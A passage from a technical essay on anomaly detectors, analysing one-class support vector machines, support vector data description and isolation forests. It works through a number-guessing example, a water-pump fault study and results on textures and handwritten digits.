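| 5 | 18.8 | 3 to 5.6 and 13 to 19 | 8.6 | 10 |
| 8 | 18.9 | 3 to 19 | 16.0 | 17 |

At kernel widths 1, 3 and 8, these are the smallest regions that cover the examples with three, two and one intervals, respectively. The width therefore limits the permitted shapes, much as the number of intervals did for minimum volume sets. However, the method does not choose the width, and the four numbers give little reason to prefer 3 over 8.

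The advantage over equal weights can be smaller than this. Muñoz and Moguerza analyse how closely the method is related to kernel density estimation, and they cite earlier numerical results in which the two performed similarly with an exponential kernel. At $\nu = 1$ the scores are identical, because the cap forces every weight to be $1/n$.

### What ν controls

An outlier here is a training example with positive slack, which the detector therefore rejects. Provided that $\rho$ is not zero, Schölkopf and colleagues prove the following:

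- The share of training examples that are outliers is at most $\nu$.
- The share that are support vectors is at least $\nu$.
- If the examples are independent draws from a distribution in which no single instance has positive probability, and the kernel is analytic and not constant, both shares converge to $\nu$ with probability one as the sample grows.

The first two parts follow from the constraints on the weights. An outlier has $\beta_i = 0$, so its weight equals the cap $1/(\nu n)$. Since the weights sum to one, there can be at most $\nu n$ outliers. No support vector's weight exceeds the cap, so there must be at least $\nu n$ support vectors for the weights to sum to one. With 100 examples and $\nu = 0.05$, the detector rejects at most five of them and has at least five support vectors.

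In small samples the bounds can be loose. The largest weight among the four numbers is 0.42, and the cap $1/(4\nu)$ stays above that until $\nu$ reaches about 0.59. Every smaller $\nu$ gives the same detector, so $\nu = 0.5$ produces no outliers, although the bound allows two. At $\nu = 0.75$, all four numbers are support vectors, and the detector rejects both 3 and 19. The accepted region shrinks to a narrow interval just above 5 and another from 13 to 18.3.

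The cap also limits the influence of any one example, so with a suitable $\nu$ the support vector machine can leave out a mislabelled number that would have stretched the smallest box.

The first two parts of the ν-property apply to training examples, but a designer needs to know how often new examples will fall outside the region. In an earlier report with the same title, Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999) described the goal as a region that a new instance falls outside with a probability of at most $\nu$. In the 2001 article, the goal is a probability equal to $\nu$. The ν-property does not guarantee either result for a finite sample.

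### Which kernels give a bounded region

With a Gaussian kernel and a positive $\rho$, the accepted region is bounded because the score falls to zero far from the examples, as in kernel density estimation. Vert and Vert (2006), in *Consistency and Convergence Rates of One-Class SVMs and Related Algorithms*, give the more general fact that every function in the space belonging to a Gaussian kernel vanishes at infinity. The same argument covers any kernel that is positive and falls to zero with distance.

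Other kernels can admit instances arbitrarily far from the examples. With the linear kernel $k(x,y) = xy$, the method puts all its weight on 3 and accepts every number from 3 upwards, including $9^{999}$. With the quadratic kernel $(1+xy)^2$, it also puts all its weight on 3, but accepts numbers from −3.67 downwards as well as from 3 upwards, so it rejects −1 and accepts −4. Every non-constant polynomial kernel gives an unbounded region, unless all the support vectors are zero, because the score grows without limit in some direction.

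A periodic kernel can reproduce the rule that Yudkowsky wanted to avoid. The kernel $\cos(\pi(x-y))$ gives any two odd numbers a similarity of exactly one, so all four examples map to the same point in feature space, and the accepted region is exactly the odd numbers. Multiplying this kernel by the Gaussian of width 5 bounds the region again. The region then contains only six whole numbers, 3, 5, 13, 15, 17 and 19, which gives the right answer in all seven cases in the guessing game, although choosing this kernel required the designer to know that parity mattered.

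### The class at the origin

Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the unknown class lies around the origin. With a linear kernel, this assumption can make the detector useless. Subtracting the mean from the four numbers, a routine step in preparing data, gives −7, −5, 3 and 9. The origin now lies among the examples, so no boundary can separate them from it. The optimum is $w = 0$ and $\rho = 0$, and the detector accepts every number.

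A Gaussian kernel avoids this failure because shifting the data leaves all the distances unchanged. The presumption then becomes a claim about similarity. An instance unlike every example has an inner product near zero with all of them, so it scores about as low as the origin. Some foreign instances fit this description, such as a brick among burritos. But if a burrito contains a trace of ricin that the measurements barely register, its similarity to an ordinary burrito stays close to 1, and it maps to a point right next to the examples.

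When there are no outliers, the one-class support vector machine finds the same direction $w$ as an ordinary support vector machine trained to separate the examples $\Phi(x_i)$ from their reflections $-\Phi(x_i)$. The method in effect treats the reflections as the negative class, but with a Gaussian kernel no instance maps to any of them, because inner products between instances are never negative.

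A designer can replace the origin with the mean of a second sample of generic instances. The examples then have to stand out from that sample, which is closer to what a user means by "unlike a burrito". But the designer is then back to deciding what the background should be.

### A bound on false rejections

Schölkopf and colleagues also prove a generalisation theorem. Lower the threshold from $\rho$ to $\rho - \gamma$, for some $\gamma > 0$, which enlarges the accepted region. With probability at least $1-q$ over the draw of the examples, a new positive instance falls outside the enlarged region with probability

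$$\Pr\big[\langle w, \Phi(x)\rangle < \rho - \gamma\big] \le \frac{2}{n}\left(c + \log\frac{n^2}{2q}\right).$$

The complexity term $c$ grows roughly as $\lVert w\rVert^2/\gamma^2$ and also grows with the total amount by which the training examples fall short of the original threshold. This is a reason to keep $\lVert w\rVert$ small, as the objective does. The theorem assumes independent sampling from a distribution in which no single instance has positive probability.

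The theorem bounds only false rejections, not false acceptances or the volume of the region, so a detector that accepted every possible instance would satisfy any such bound. The theorem also does not cover the region that the algorithm actually returns, because the bound becomes infinite as $\gamma$ approaches zero.

With the four numbers, using the allowance $\gamma$ to lower the threshold by 10% joins the two intervals into a single region from 1.2 to 20.3, slightly longer than the one from the equally weighted density estimate. The scores in the gap were at most 8% below the threshold, so even this modest allowance cancels the entire gain from reweighting.

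The bound can suffer from the curse of dimensionality even though the number of measurements does not appear in its formula. In many dimensions, any two examples may have almost no similarity under a kernel narrow enough to show fine structure. The weights are then about $1/n$ each, and so are $\rho$ and $\lVert w\rVert^2$. Since a useful $\gamma$ cannot exceed $\rho$, the ratio $\lVert w\rVert^2/\gamma^2$ is at least about $n$, and dividing it by $n$ no longer makes the bound small enough to guarantee anything.

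### Handwritten zeros

Schölkopf and colleagues tested the method on scanned digits from the US Postal Service, each an image of 16 by 16 pixels. They trained a detector with a Gaussian kernel on zeros alone, then gave it unseen zeros and the nine other digits.

| $\nu$ | Zeros accepted | Other digits accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% | none |
| 5% | 91% | 7% |

The first detector is very conservative. It made no false acceptances, but it rejected more than half of the genuine zeros. The second is more useful for reading zeros but much less safe. It accepted about 327 of the 359 zeros in the test set and about 115 of the 1,648 other digits, so roughly a quarter of what it accepted was wrong.

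In both cases the detector rejected a larger fraction of the new zeros than $\nu$, 56% when $\nu$ was 50% and 9% when it was 5%. This doesn't contradict the $\nu$-property, which held on the training zeros.

The experiment benefited somewhat from negative examples, because Schölkopf and colleagues took the kernel width from earlier work on the same images, where it was a common value for support vector machines trained to tell the ten digits apart. A learner given only zeros could not have obtained the width this way. The false acceptances were also counted only among other digits, and an image that a program found by searching for a high score could be quite different from anything in the test set.

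### Does the region approach a density level set?

The ν-property implies that about the right share of the examples falls inside the region as the sample grows. It doesn't imply that the region has the smallest possible volume for that share. That was an open question until 2006, when Vert and Vert proved a version of the minimum-volume claim.

They write the method as minimising

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max(0,\,1 - f(X_i)) + \lambda\lVert f\rVert^2,$$

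where $f$ is the score scaled so that the usual threshold is 1, and $\lVert f\rVert$ is the norm that belongs to the Gaussian kernel. In large samples, each value of $\nu$ corresponds to one value of $\lambda$. Theory for ordinary support vector machines usually lets $\lambda$ shrink to zero as data accumulate. Here that is impossible, because $\lambda$ determines how much of the distribution the region should hold. Vert and Vert therefore keep $\lambda$ fixed and let the kernel width $h$ shrink.

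As $h$ approaches zero, the kernel's norm approaches the ordinary one, the integral of $f(x)^2$. The problem then splits into a separate one at each point. If $p(x)$ is the density there, the best value $a$ minimises

$$p(x)\max(0,\,1-a) + \lambda a^2.$$

Below $a = 1$, the derivative is $-p(x) + 2\lambda a$, so the minimum is at $p(x)/(2\lambda)$ if this is less than 1, and at 1 otherwise. The score therefore converges to the density divided by $2\lambda$ and capped at 1. It is proportional to the density where instances are rare, but flat in the dense parts of the concept. A similar effect appeared on a small scale in the example with four numbers, where the crowded 3 and 5 lost weight and the isolated 19 gained it.

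Vert and Vert conclude that, for any level $\mu$ below $2\lambda$, the region where $f(x) \ge \mu/(2\lambda)$ approaches the density level set at $\mu$, in the sense that its deficit in excess mass goes to zero. The result requires independent sampling and a bounded density that is zero outside some bounded region. The kernel width must also shrink slowly enough that $nh^{d+\varepsilon}$ grows without limit for some $\varepsilon > 0$, where $d$ is the number of measurements. (The condition printed in the article has the width shrinking faster than this, which looks like a slip, since the error bound needs the opposite and the proof uses $h = n^{-1/(4d)}$.)

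The level $\mu$ must be strictly below $2\lambda$, which excludes the standard decision rule. That rule accepts $x$ when $f(x) \ge 1$, which corresponds to the level $2\lambda$, where the limiting score becomes flat. A tiny error in $f$ can then determine whether the detector accepts an instance from the densest part of the concept. Schölkopf and colleagues' theorem has a similar gap at the returned threshold. A designer can avoid the problem without loosening the region by setting $\lambda$ slightly above $\mu/2$ and the threshold slightly below 1.

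Vert and Vert also bound how fast the score converges. If the truncated density is fairly smooth, the squared distance between it and the learned score shrinks at a rate of about

$$n^{-2/(4+3d)}.$$

Halving this bound takes about 11 times as many examples in one dimension and 4.3 billion times as many in 20 dimensions. Because it is an upper bound on the error, the method may learn faster than this, but the guarantee is of no practical use for a concept with 20 independent measurements.

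## Support vector data description

Support vector data description (SVDD), which David Tax and Robert Duin introduced in 1999, encloses the examples in the smallest possible sphere and accepts whatever falls inside it. The one-class support vector machine instead places its boundary relative to the origin, which may have nothing to do with the examples. In *Support Vector Data Description*, Tax and Duin (2004) say that a good description covers all the positive examples "but includes no superfluous space".

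### A sphere with slack

For a sphere with centre $a$ and radius $R$, the learner solves

$$\min_{a,R,\xi}\ R^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x_i - a\rVert^2 \le R^2 + \xi_i,\ \ \xi_i \ge 0.$$

The slack $\xi_i$ is positive for an example left outside, and $C$ sets the price of leaving it there. Attaching a multiplier $\alpha_i$ to each example's constraint and setting the derivatives to zero gives $a = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$, so the centre is a weighted average of the examples. The dual problem is

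$$\max_\alpha\ \sum_i \alpha_i\langle x_i,x_i\rangle - \sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\langle x_i,x_j\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\alpha_i\le C,\ \ \sum_i\alpha_i = 1.$$

The learner chooses the weights $\alpha_i$ that maximise the weighted variance of the examples. For 3, 5, 13 and 19, the variance is largest when 3 and 19 each have weight one half. The sphere then has centre 11 and radius 8, and accepts everything from 3 to 19. The numbers 5 and 13 have zero weight, so the learner could discard them.

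With the linear kernel, the one-class support vector machine accepted every number from 3 upwards, and after the mean was subtracted, it accepted every number. The sphere avoids both problems because it is always bounded and shifts with the data.

A sphere is a crude shape, so Tax and Duin replace the inner products with a kernel, which amounts to fitting the sphere in feature space. (Deep SVDD, a later descendant, uses a neural network for the mapping.) The squared distance of an instance from the centre becomes

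$$\lVert\Phi(x)-a\rVert^2 = k(x,x) - 2\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(x_i,x) + \lVert a\rVert^2.$$

If the kernel depends only on the difference between two instances, as the Gaussian does, $k(x,x)$ is the same for every $x$, so the first term of the dual is constant. Maximising the rest means minimising $\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j k(x_i,x_j)$, which is the dual of the one-class support vector machine with $C = 1/(\nu n)$. The two methods therefore give the same weights and accept the same region. Tax also argues geometrically that when all instances lie on a sphere around the origin, a flat boundary and a second sphere can cut off the same cap.

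### Why polynomial kernels leave empty regions

With a polynomial kernel, $k(x,x)$ varies and the two methods differ. The quadratic kernel $(1+xy)^2$ gives a sphere that accepts numbers from 3 to 19, but also those from −18.9 to −3.1, where there are no examples. The kernel maps a number mainly according to its square, so −10 ends up close to 10. The sphere is still better than the one-class support vector machine with the same kernel, whose region was unbounded in both directions.

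Higher degrees make this worse. The inner product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. If the examples lie far from the origin, the angles are small and the cosines are close to one, so the inner product depends mostly on the lengths. Raising it to the tenth power greatly exaggerates the differences in length. In Tax's example, a banana-shaped cloud of points, the points farthest from the origin determined the boundary, and the detector accepted large empty areas.

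Rescaling each measurement to the same variance helps somewhat, but it also amplifies measurements that contain only noise. In cross-validation on one class of glass fragments, a cubic kernel on rescaled data gave a 75% error rate, compared with 15% for the Gaussian kernel. But the cubic kernel did slightly better on two of the three iris species.

### Boundaries and densities

Tax's main argument for SVDD is that density estimation requires a typical sample of future cases, and the training examples may not be one. Somebody usually has to produce the examples, and may not know how often each kind of case will occur. For example, an engineer can run a machine at its highest and lowest permitted speeds without knowing how much time it will spend at each. The examples then mark out the permitted area, but their frequencies don't show how often each speed will be used. Tax concludes that one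 should model the boundary of the area and not the density within it.

Suppose a person teaching a concept shows the number 3 a hundred times, and 5, 13 and 19 once each. A kernel density estimate of width 5, with its threshold at the lowest density among the examples, accepts everything from about −11 to 19. If each number is shown only once, it accepts 0.15 to 19. The repetitions raise the density far below 3 but hardly change it at 19, where the threshold is set. SVDD with a Gaussian kernel of the same width accepts 3 to 5.6 and 13 to 19 in both cases, because without slack the smallest sphere depends only on which examples appear.

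With slack, SVDD takes account of how often each example occurs. If the designer allows the detector to reject 5% of the examples, it rejects both 13 and 19, which are now only two examples out of 103, and accepts only 3 to 5. Vert and Vert's theorem also applies to SVDD, because SVDD and the one-class SVM are equivalent for a Gaussian kernel. With slack and a shrinking kernel width, SVDD approaches a density level set, so its settings determine whether it models a boundary or a density. A teacher who picks a few rare but important examples should allow no slack, but then a single mislabelled example can stretch the region.

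Tax tested the argument on artificial data, drawing training examples from a triangular distribution and test instances uniformly from a square. With large samples, SVDD and a self-organising map (a grid of prototypes fitted to the data) gave the best results, while kernel density estimation did worse than simple clustering. With only 10 examples, kernel density and nearest-neighbour detectors worked well, because a rough estimate of the data's centre and spread was enough.

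### The water pump

The more realistic test used vibration sensors on a small submersible water pump. Tax converted the recordings into spectra with 64 measurements each. The normal readings covered five speeds and three loads, and the faulty ones came from a pump with a loose foundation, an imbalance or a failed bearing. He trained the detectors on five selections of normal readings, then tested them on normal and faulty readings from the full range of speeds and loads.

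The main alternatives to SVDD were a single Gaussian distribution, a kernel density estimate, and a nearest-neighbour detector, which divides an instance's distance to its nearest example by that example's distance to its own nearest neighbour.

| Speeds in training (Hz) | Loads (kW) | Examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46, 48, 50, 52, 54 | 2.5, 2.9, 3.3 | 216 | Nearest neighbour best, SVDD good |
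| 46, 50, 54 | 2.9, 3.3 | 83 | SVDD best |
| 46, 54 | 2.5, 3.3 | 64 | SVDD best |
| 50 | 2.5, 2.9, 3.3 | 41 | All poor, SVDD slightly ahead |
| 46, 48, 50, 52, 54 | 2.9 | 78 | Nearest neighbour best, SVDD relatively poor |

(For the set with 41 examples, Tax first reduced the 64 measurements to five.)

SVDD clearly outperformed the other detectors when the training set included the extreme speeds but left out some of those in between. On the set with 83 examples, the Gaussian model accepted every test reading, including all the faults. The kernel density and nearest-neighbour detectors accepted only about half of the normal test readings, even at their loosest settings, because they could not cover the gaps between clusters of examples. They did even worse with 64 examples. SVDD covered the gaps and still rejected many of the faults.

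This supports the argument about sampling, but is less clearly a success for conservatism. The rival methods erred on the side of caution by rejecting normal readings at untested speeds. SVDD did better because it accepted areas without examples, and these areas happened to be legitimate. A pump that runs properly at 46 and 54 Hz probably also runs properly at 50. In the number game, filling the gap between 5 and 13 in the same way would admit 6, 8 and 10.

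When the training set included every condition, SVDD had little advantage over density methods. Tax found the same with handwritten zeros, where kernel density estimation was much more accurate than SVDD, particularly when the measurements were raw pixels. He advises using a density method if training and test instances come from the same distribution, and a boundary method if they do not.

The choice of sensors also mattered. With all five sensors and a threshold loose enough to accept every normal reading, the detectors caught fewer than 40% of the faults. Dropping the two noisiest sensors raised this to more than 80%.

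### Support vectors and dimension

The number of support vectors gives an estimate of false rejection. Tax derives it by leaving out one example at a time, fitting the sphere to the others, and checking whether the new sphere accepts the missing example. There are three main cases:

- An example inside the sphere has no weight, so the sphere stays the same without it and accepts it.
- An example on the boundary usually holds the sphere in place. Without it the sphere shrinks and rejects it.
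- An example already outside the sphere stays outside.

The leave-one-out error is therefore at most the share of examples that are support vectors. It can be lower when more examples lie on the boundary than are needed to determine the sphere. For the four numbers, 3 and 19 are support vectors, so the share is one half. This equals the chance that a fourth independent draw falls outside the range of the first three.

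In $d$ dimensions, at most $d+1$ of the examples determine the smallest sphere around them all. A sphere fitted without slack to $n-1$ independent examples therefore has an expected false rejection rate of at most $(d+1)/n$, whatever the distribution. With 20 measurements per example, 419 examples keep this expected rate to at most 5%. The bound does not limit how much empty space the sphere contains.

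In Tax's experiments with Gaussian data, the plain sphere needed on average about 3 support vectors in 2 dimensions, 5 in 5 dimensions, 7 in 10 and 11 in 25. With 50 examples, these averages imply false rejection rates of about 6% in 2 dimensions and 23% in 25. These rates are effectively minimums, because flexible kernels need more support vectors than the plain sphere. A designer can lower them by moving the threshold outwards, but this enlarges the region. When the data varied mostly in one direction, forming a long, thin ellipsoid, the average was only 3.2 support vectors even in 25 dimensions.

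SVDD's built-in estimate of false rejection depends on independent sampling. Tax warns that it will be far off if the examples cover the right area but not in the right proportions, which is the situation for which he recommends SVDD.

### Adding negative examples

If some negative examples are available, the learner can require them to lie outside the sphere, with slack variables and a penalty of their own. The centre becomes

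$$a = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i - \sum_l \alpha_l x_l,$$

where $l$ runs over the negative examples, so each one with positive weight pushes the centre away from itself. A negative example that is already outside has no weight and changes nothing. In the number game, 28 would have no effect on the plain sphere.

A negative example inside the sphere can shrink the accepted region. With a Gaussian kernel of width 8, SVDD accepts everything from 3 to 19. If 9 is a negative example that the learner must exclude, the region splits into two intervals, 3 to 9 and 12.4 to 19, with 9 on the boundary. The total length falls from 16 to 12.6.

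Adding a negative example can also make the region larger. With a kernel of width 5, the region without negative examples is 3 to 5.6 and 13 to 19, a total length of 8.6. Suppose the learner must also exclude 14, which the guessing game ruled out. The new region contains everything from 3 to 19 except the numbers between 13 and 14, a total length of 15. An extra constraint can never shrink the smallest sphere in feature space, and here the sphere moves to avoid 14 by taking in the gap between 5 and 13.

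Tax noticed that a plain sphere adjusted to exclude a negative example no longer fits tightly around the rest of the data, and recommended a more flexible kernel. In his experiments with a Gaussian kernel, training with negative examples cut the error on one class of glass from 29% to 12%, but raised it on one class of another data set from 7% to 9%. When many negative examples were available, ordinary two-class classifiers usually did better.

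### Choosing the kernel width with artificial outliers

A designer can set the kernel width from the number of support vectors. Tax starts with the smallest distance between two examples and increases the width until the share of support vectors falls to the permitted rate of false rejection. But the penalty $C$ also affects this share, so many combinations of the two settings give the same rate. In their 2001 article, Tax and Duin choose between them by also estimating the volume of the region. They scatter artificial outliers uniformly and minimise

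$$\lambda\,\frac{\text{number of support vectors}}{n} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\text{artificial outliers accepted}}{\text{artificial outliers}},$$

where $\lambda$ is usually one half.

They draw the outliers from the smallest sphere around the examples, since most points from a box would land in its corners. To generate a point, they take a random direction from a Gaussian distribution and then choose a radius. In a ball of radius one, the share of the volume within a distance $r$ of the centre is $r^d$, so the radius should be $u^{1/d}$ for a uniform random number $u$. (The article prints the exponent as $2/d$, which would put too many points near the centre. The journal lists errata for it.)

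With very few examples, the criterion can favour memorising them. For the four numbers, a kernel of width 5 gives three support vectors and an accepted region that fills 54% of the sphere, for a total of 0.64. A kernel narrow enough to accept only the four examples makes all of them support vectors, and the accepted region has almost no volume, for a lower total of 0.5.

The criterion fails in the opposite way when the data have many dimensions. Tax and Duin trained SVDD on 400 patches of one texture, each 16 by 16 pixels, and tested it on patches of that texture and another. They used 100,000 artificial outliers and reduced each patch's 256 pixel values to fewer measurements.

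| Measurements | Artificial outliers drawn from | Target patches rejected | Other patches accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | sphere | 4.9% | 42% |
| 35 | sphere | 3.0% | 40% |
| 12 | sphere | 6.5% | 16% |
| 12 | box | 1.6% | 51% |

With 160 measurements, almost none of the artificial outliers fell inside the region, so the criterion did not favour a smaller region and the kernel stayed wide. The features themselves did not cause the problem at 35 measurements, because some hand-picked settings rejected 11% of the target patches and accepted only 8% of the others.

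On a third pair of textures, SVDD accepted 99% of the patches from the non-target texture. The target texture consisted of long straws and the other of shorter ones. In feature space, the short straws formed a compact cluster inside the region of the long ones, so a tighter outer boundary would not have excluded them.

### What the slack measures

Tax describes slack as the distance by which an example lies outside the sphere. It is in fact the squared distance from the centre minus the squared radius. Pauwels and Ambekar (2011), in *One Class Classification for Anomaly Detection*, argue that slack defined in this way has no clear geometric meaning. (In two or more dimensions it is the squared length of a tangent from the example to the sphere, but a designer is unlikely to have a price in mind for that.)

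For the four numbers with $C = 0.4$, the plain sphere has centre 9.8 and radius 4.8, so it accepts 5 to 14.6 and rejects 3 and 19. The number 19 is 4.4 outside the sphere, but its slack is 61.6. An example outside the sphere has the full weight $C$ in the average that determines the centre, however far away it is. If a recording error turns 19 into 119, the centre moves by 40. The detector still rejects the faulty number, but it now accepts everything from 5 to 94.6, a region about nine times as long as before.

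Pauwels and Ambekar propose two new definitions of slack and report that one is more robust to outliers and gives tighter boundaries. A simple alternative, defining slack as the plain distance outside the sphere, shows how a new definition can help. If the learner then minimises $R + C\sum_i\xi_i$ with the same $C$, the region is 5 to 13 whether the last number is 19 or 119.

The original definition is less harmful with a Gaussian kernel. Slack is then twice the amount by which an example's score falls below the threshold, which is easier to interpret. A distant outlier also cannot move the centre far, because every instance maps to a point at distance one from the origin. The outlier raises scores by at most $C$ around itself and by almost nothing near the other examples.

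## Isolation forests

An isolation forest measures how unusual an instance is by counting the random cuts needed to separate it from the examples. Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou introduced the method in 2008. Kernel and nearest-neighbour detectors depend on distances, but Liu, Ting and Zhou (2012) point out in *Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection* that isolation forests need neither distances nor a density estimate. They observe that anomalies are "few and different", so random cuts tend to isolate them early.

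### Random cuts and path lengths

The learner builds many trees, each in the same way:

1. Draw a small random subsample of the examples.
2. Pick a random measurement from those that vary within the subsample, and a random cut point between its lowest and highest values there.
3. Send the examples at or below the cut to one side and the rest to the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on each side, using only the range of the examples on that side. Stop when every example is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit, normally the base-2 logarithm of the subsample size.

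To score an instance $x$, the detector follows the cuts down each tree and counts them. This count is the path length. If the path ends at a group of $m$ examples that the tree never separated, the detector adds $c(m)$, an estimate of the cuts still needed. With $\bar h(x)$ for the average over all trees and $n$ for the subsample size, the score is

$$s(x) = 2^{-\bar h(x)/c(n)}, \qquad c(n) = 2H(n-1) - \frac{2(n-1)}{n},$$

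where $H(i) = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1i$. The constant $c(n)$ is the average path length for $n$ evenly spaced numbers, so a typical instance scores about one half. Short paths push the score towards one, and the detector accepts an instance when its score is at or below a threshold.

*Package ‘isotree’* (Cortes, 2024), the manual for one implementation, states that the original papers recommend 256 examples per tree and 100 trees. For 256 examples, $c(n)$ is about 10.2 and the depth limit is 8. Small subsamples save time and memory. Liu and colleagues also use them to counter two problems in contaminated data. Swamping occurs when anomalies lie so close to ordinary instances that the detector flags both, and masking occurs when anomalies are numerous enough to hide one another.

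### Exact scores for the four numbers

Suppose every tree uses all of 3, 5, 13 and 19 and has no depth limit. One can then find the expected path length of 19 by asking which gaps between neighbouring examples add a cut to its path. A cut between 3 and 5 does so only if it comes before any cut between 5 and 19, since a cut there would already have separated 19 from the gap. Cuts fall uniformly, so the probability is the length of the gap divided by the distance from 3 to 19, or 2/16. The gap from 5 to 13 likewise adds a cut with probability 8/14, and the gap from 13 to 19 always adds one. The expected path length is therefore

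$$\frac{2}{16} + \frac{8}{14} + 1 \approx 1.70.$$

For $n$ examples in increasing order, the same reasoning gives

$$\bar h(x_i) = \sum_{k<i}\frac{x_{k+1} - x_k}{x_i - x_k} + \sum_{k>i}\frac{x_k - x_{k-1}}{x_k - x_i}.$$

In *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved this formula by treating tree growth as a random walk. Its state is the pair of outermost examples still together with $x_i$, and each cut moves one end of the pair inwards until only $x_i$ is left. They also showed that the path length of a new number between two examples changes linearly from one example's path length to the other's.

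| Number | Expected path length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.18 | 0.499 |
| 3 | 2.18 | 0.499 |
| 5 | 2.43 | 0.460 |
| 9 | 2.31 | 0.477 |
| 13 | 2.20 | 0.495 |
| 19 | 1.70 | 0.581 |
| $9^{999}$ | 1.70 | 0.581 |

Every cut lies between 3 and 19, so $9^{999}$ is on the same side of every cut as 19 and gets the same score. Any threshold that accepts 19 therefore accepts every larger number. It also accepts every smaller number, since no number has a shorter path than 19. The accepted region is thus the whole line, which is even wider than "all odd numbers".

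A stricter threshold helps only partly. With a threshold of one half, the detector rejects 19 but accepts everything below about 13.4, including −1 and numbers far below it. The accepted region is bounded only if the threshold is low enough to reject both 3 and 19. For example, a threshold equal to the score of 13 gives the interval from 3.2 to 13. This interval still contains 9, which lies in the widest gap but scores as more normal than three of the four examples.

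### Outside the range of the examples

The same thing happens with any number of measurements. Let $l_j$ and $u_j$ be the lowest and highest values of measurement $j$ among the examples, so that these values define the smallest box around them. For any instance $x$, let $\pi(x)$ be the nearest point in the box, with

$$\pi(x)_j = \min\{\max\{x_j, l_j\}, u_j\}.$$

Every cut on measurement $j$ lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$. If $x_j$ is above $u_j$, both $x$ and $\pi(x)$ are on the upper side of the cut, and if $x_j$ is below $l_j$, both are on the lower side. Otherwise they have the same value of that measurement. They therefore follow the same path down every tree and receive the same score, whatever the forest's subsamples, depth limit or number of trees.

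An isolation forest that accepts a point on a face of the box therefore accepts everything straight out from that point, without limit. The accepted region is bounded only if the forest rejects every point on the surface of the box. Each face contains at least one example, so a forest with a bounded region has to reject every example that has the highest or lowest value of any measurement.

With one measurement and 1,000 examples, this condition requires rejecting only two examples. With 100 independent measurements, about 181 of the 1,000 examples are extreme in at least one, so a bounded region would reject at least 18% of the training data.

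An isolation forest cannot produce a bounded region if some measurement never varies among the examples. The smallest box around the examples is then flat in that direction, so every point in the box is on its surface. If the learner records whether each number is odd, and all the examples are, the smallest box excludes the even numbers, as before. But the forest cannot cut a measurement that is always "odd", so its scores don't change. Similarly, in the burrito problem, if none of the example burritos contains botulinum, the forest never cuts on the amount of botulinum and gives a burrito the same score however much it contains, whereas the smallest box would reject a burrito with any trace of it.

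Unboundedness matters less for an instance that is extreme in many measurements at once. Its nearest point in the box is then close to a corner, where there are usually few examples. Suppose a large number $n$ of examples fill the box evenly, and an instance lies outside the range in $k$ of $d$ measurements but is ordinary in the others. Each cut divides the remaining examples into two groups. In an ordinary measurement, the instance is more likely to be in the larger group, and the logarithm of the number of examples still with it falls by one half on average. In an extreme measurement, it is equally likely to be in either group, and the average fall is one. The expected path length is therefore approximately

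$$\frac{2\ln n}{1 + k/d}.$$

An instance that is extreme in every measurement has about half the usual path length and a score near 0.71. If an instance is extreme in only one of 100 measurements, its path is 1% shorter than usual and its score is about 0.503. A program that pushes a single neglected variable to an extreme value, as in Russell's warning, would hardly change the score.

Cortes describes an optional correction, off by default, that subtracts one from the path length whenever the tested value is further from the cut than the whole range of the examples at that point in the tree. For the four numbers, with the threshold set to the score that 19 receives, the correction shrinks the accepted region from the whole line to two intervals, 2.0 to 6.8 and 8.6 to 19. The correction is weaker with many measurements, because an extreme value in one measurement cancels only the cuts on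 that measurement. If the other cuts keep the path long enough, the region stays unbounded.

Another remedy is to change the score. *PIDForest*, a related method, labels each leaf by its sparsity instead of its depth, so the score again depends on volume.

### Bands and ghost clusters

Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018), in *Extended Isolation Forest*, trained a forest on points from a round Gaussian distribution centred at (0, 0) and examined its scores across the plane. The scores should rise equally in all directions from the centre, but bands of low scores extended outwards along both axes. The point (4, 0) may look much more normal than (3, 3), although both are at a similar distance from the centre, because (4, 0) is extreme in only one of the two measurements.

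A second data set had clusters at (0, 10) and (10, 0). The forest produced two more regions of low scores near (0, 0) and (10, 10), where there were no examples. Hariri and colleagues call these "ghost" clusters.

Ghost clusters arise because each cut reduces the range that later cuts can use. Suppose the first cut separates the two clusters by horizontal position. The point (0, 0) then stays with the cluster at (0, 10), and later cuts use only that cluster's range. For these cuts, (0, 0) is equivalent to a point on the cluster's lower edge, directly below its centre. If the first cut separates the clusters by vertical position instead, (0, 0) stays with the cluster at (10, 0) and is equivalent to a point on its left edge. In both cases, (0, 0) is extreme in only one measurement. The point (5, 5), halfway between the clusters, is extreme in both, so it tends to be scored as less normal than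 the ghost at (0, 0).

A detector can thus combine the horizontal position of one kind of example with the vertical position of another, much as the smallest box does at its corners. In a third data set, the examples followed a noisy wave. The forest treated the wave as one large rectangle and gave low scores to the empty spaces between its peaks.

### Slanted cuts

Hariri and colleagues first tried rotating each subsample by a random angle before building its tree, which averaged out much of the distortion. They preferred to choose a new direction for every cut. The extended isolation forest draws a random direction $v$ and a random point $p$ within the range of the remaining examples, and sends an instance to one side if

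$$(x - p)\cdot v \le 0$$

and to the other side otherwise. With two measurements, the cuts are sloping lines.

The slanted cuts removed both the bands and the ghost clusters. To measure the improvement, Hariri and colleagues trained each forest on 2,000 points and added 200 anomalies. The probability that a random anomaly scored higher than a random ordinary point rose from 0.869 to 0.999 for the two clusters and from 0.809 to 0.924 for the wave. The gains on real data were mostly smaller.

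However, slanted cuts don't guarantee a bounded region. Consider an instance $x = rw$ that moves away from the data in a fixed direction $w$ as $r$ grows. The test becomes

$$r\,(w\cdot v) - p\cdot v \le 0,$$

and for large $r$ only the sign of $w\cdot v$ matters. The instance eventually takes a fixed path down every tree, so its score stops changing. If the threshold is above that final score, the detector accepts everything from some distance onwards in that direction. Hariri and colleagues saw the average score level off in this way far from a round cluster.

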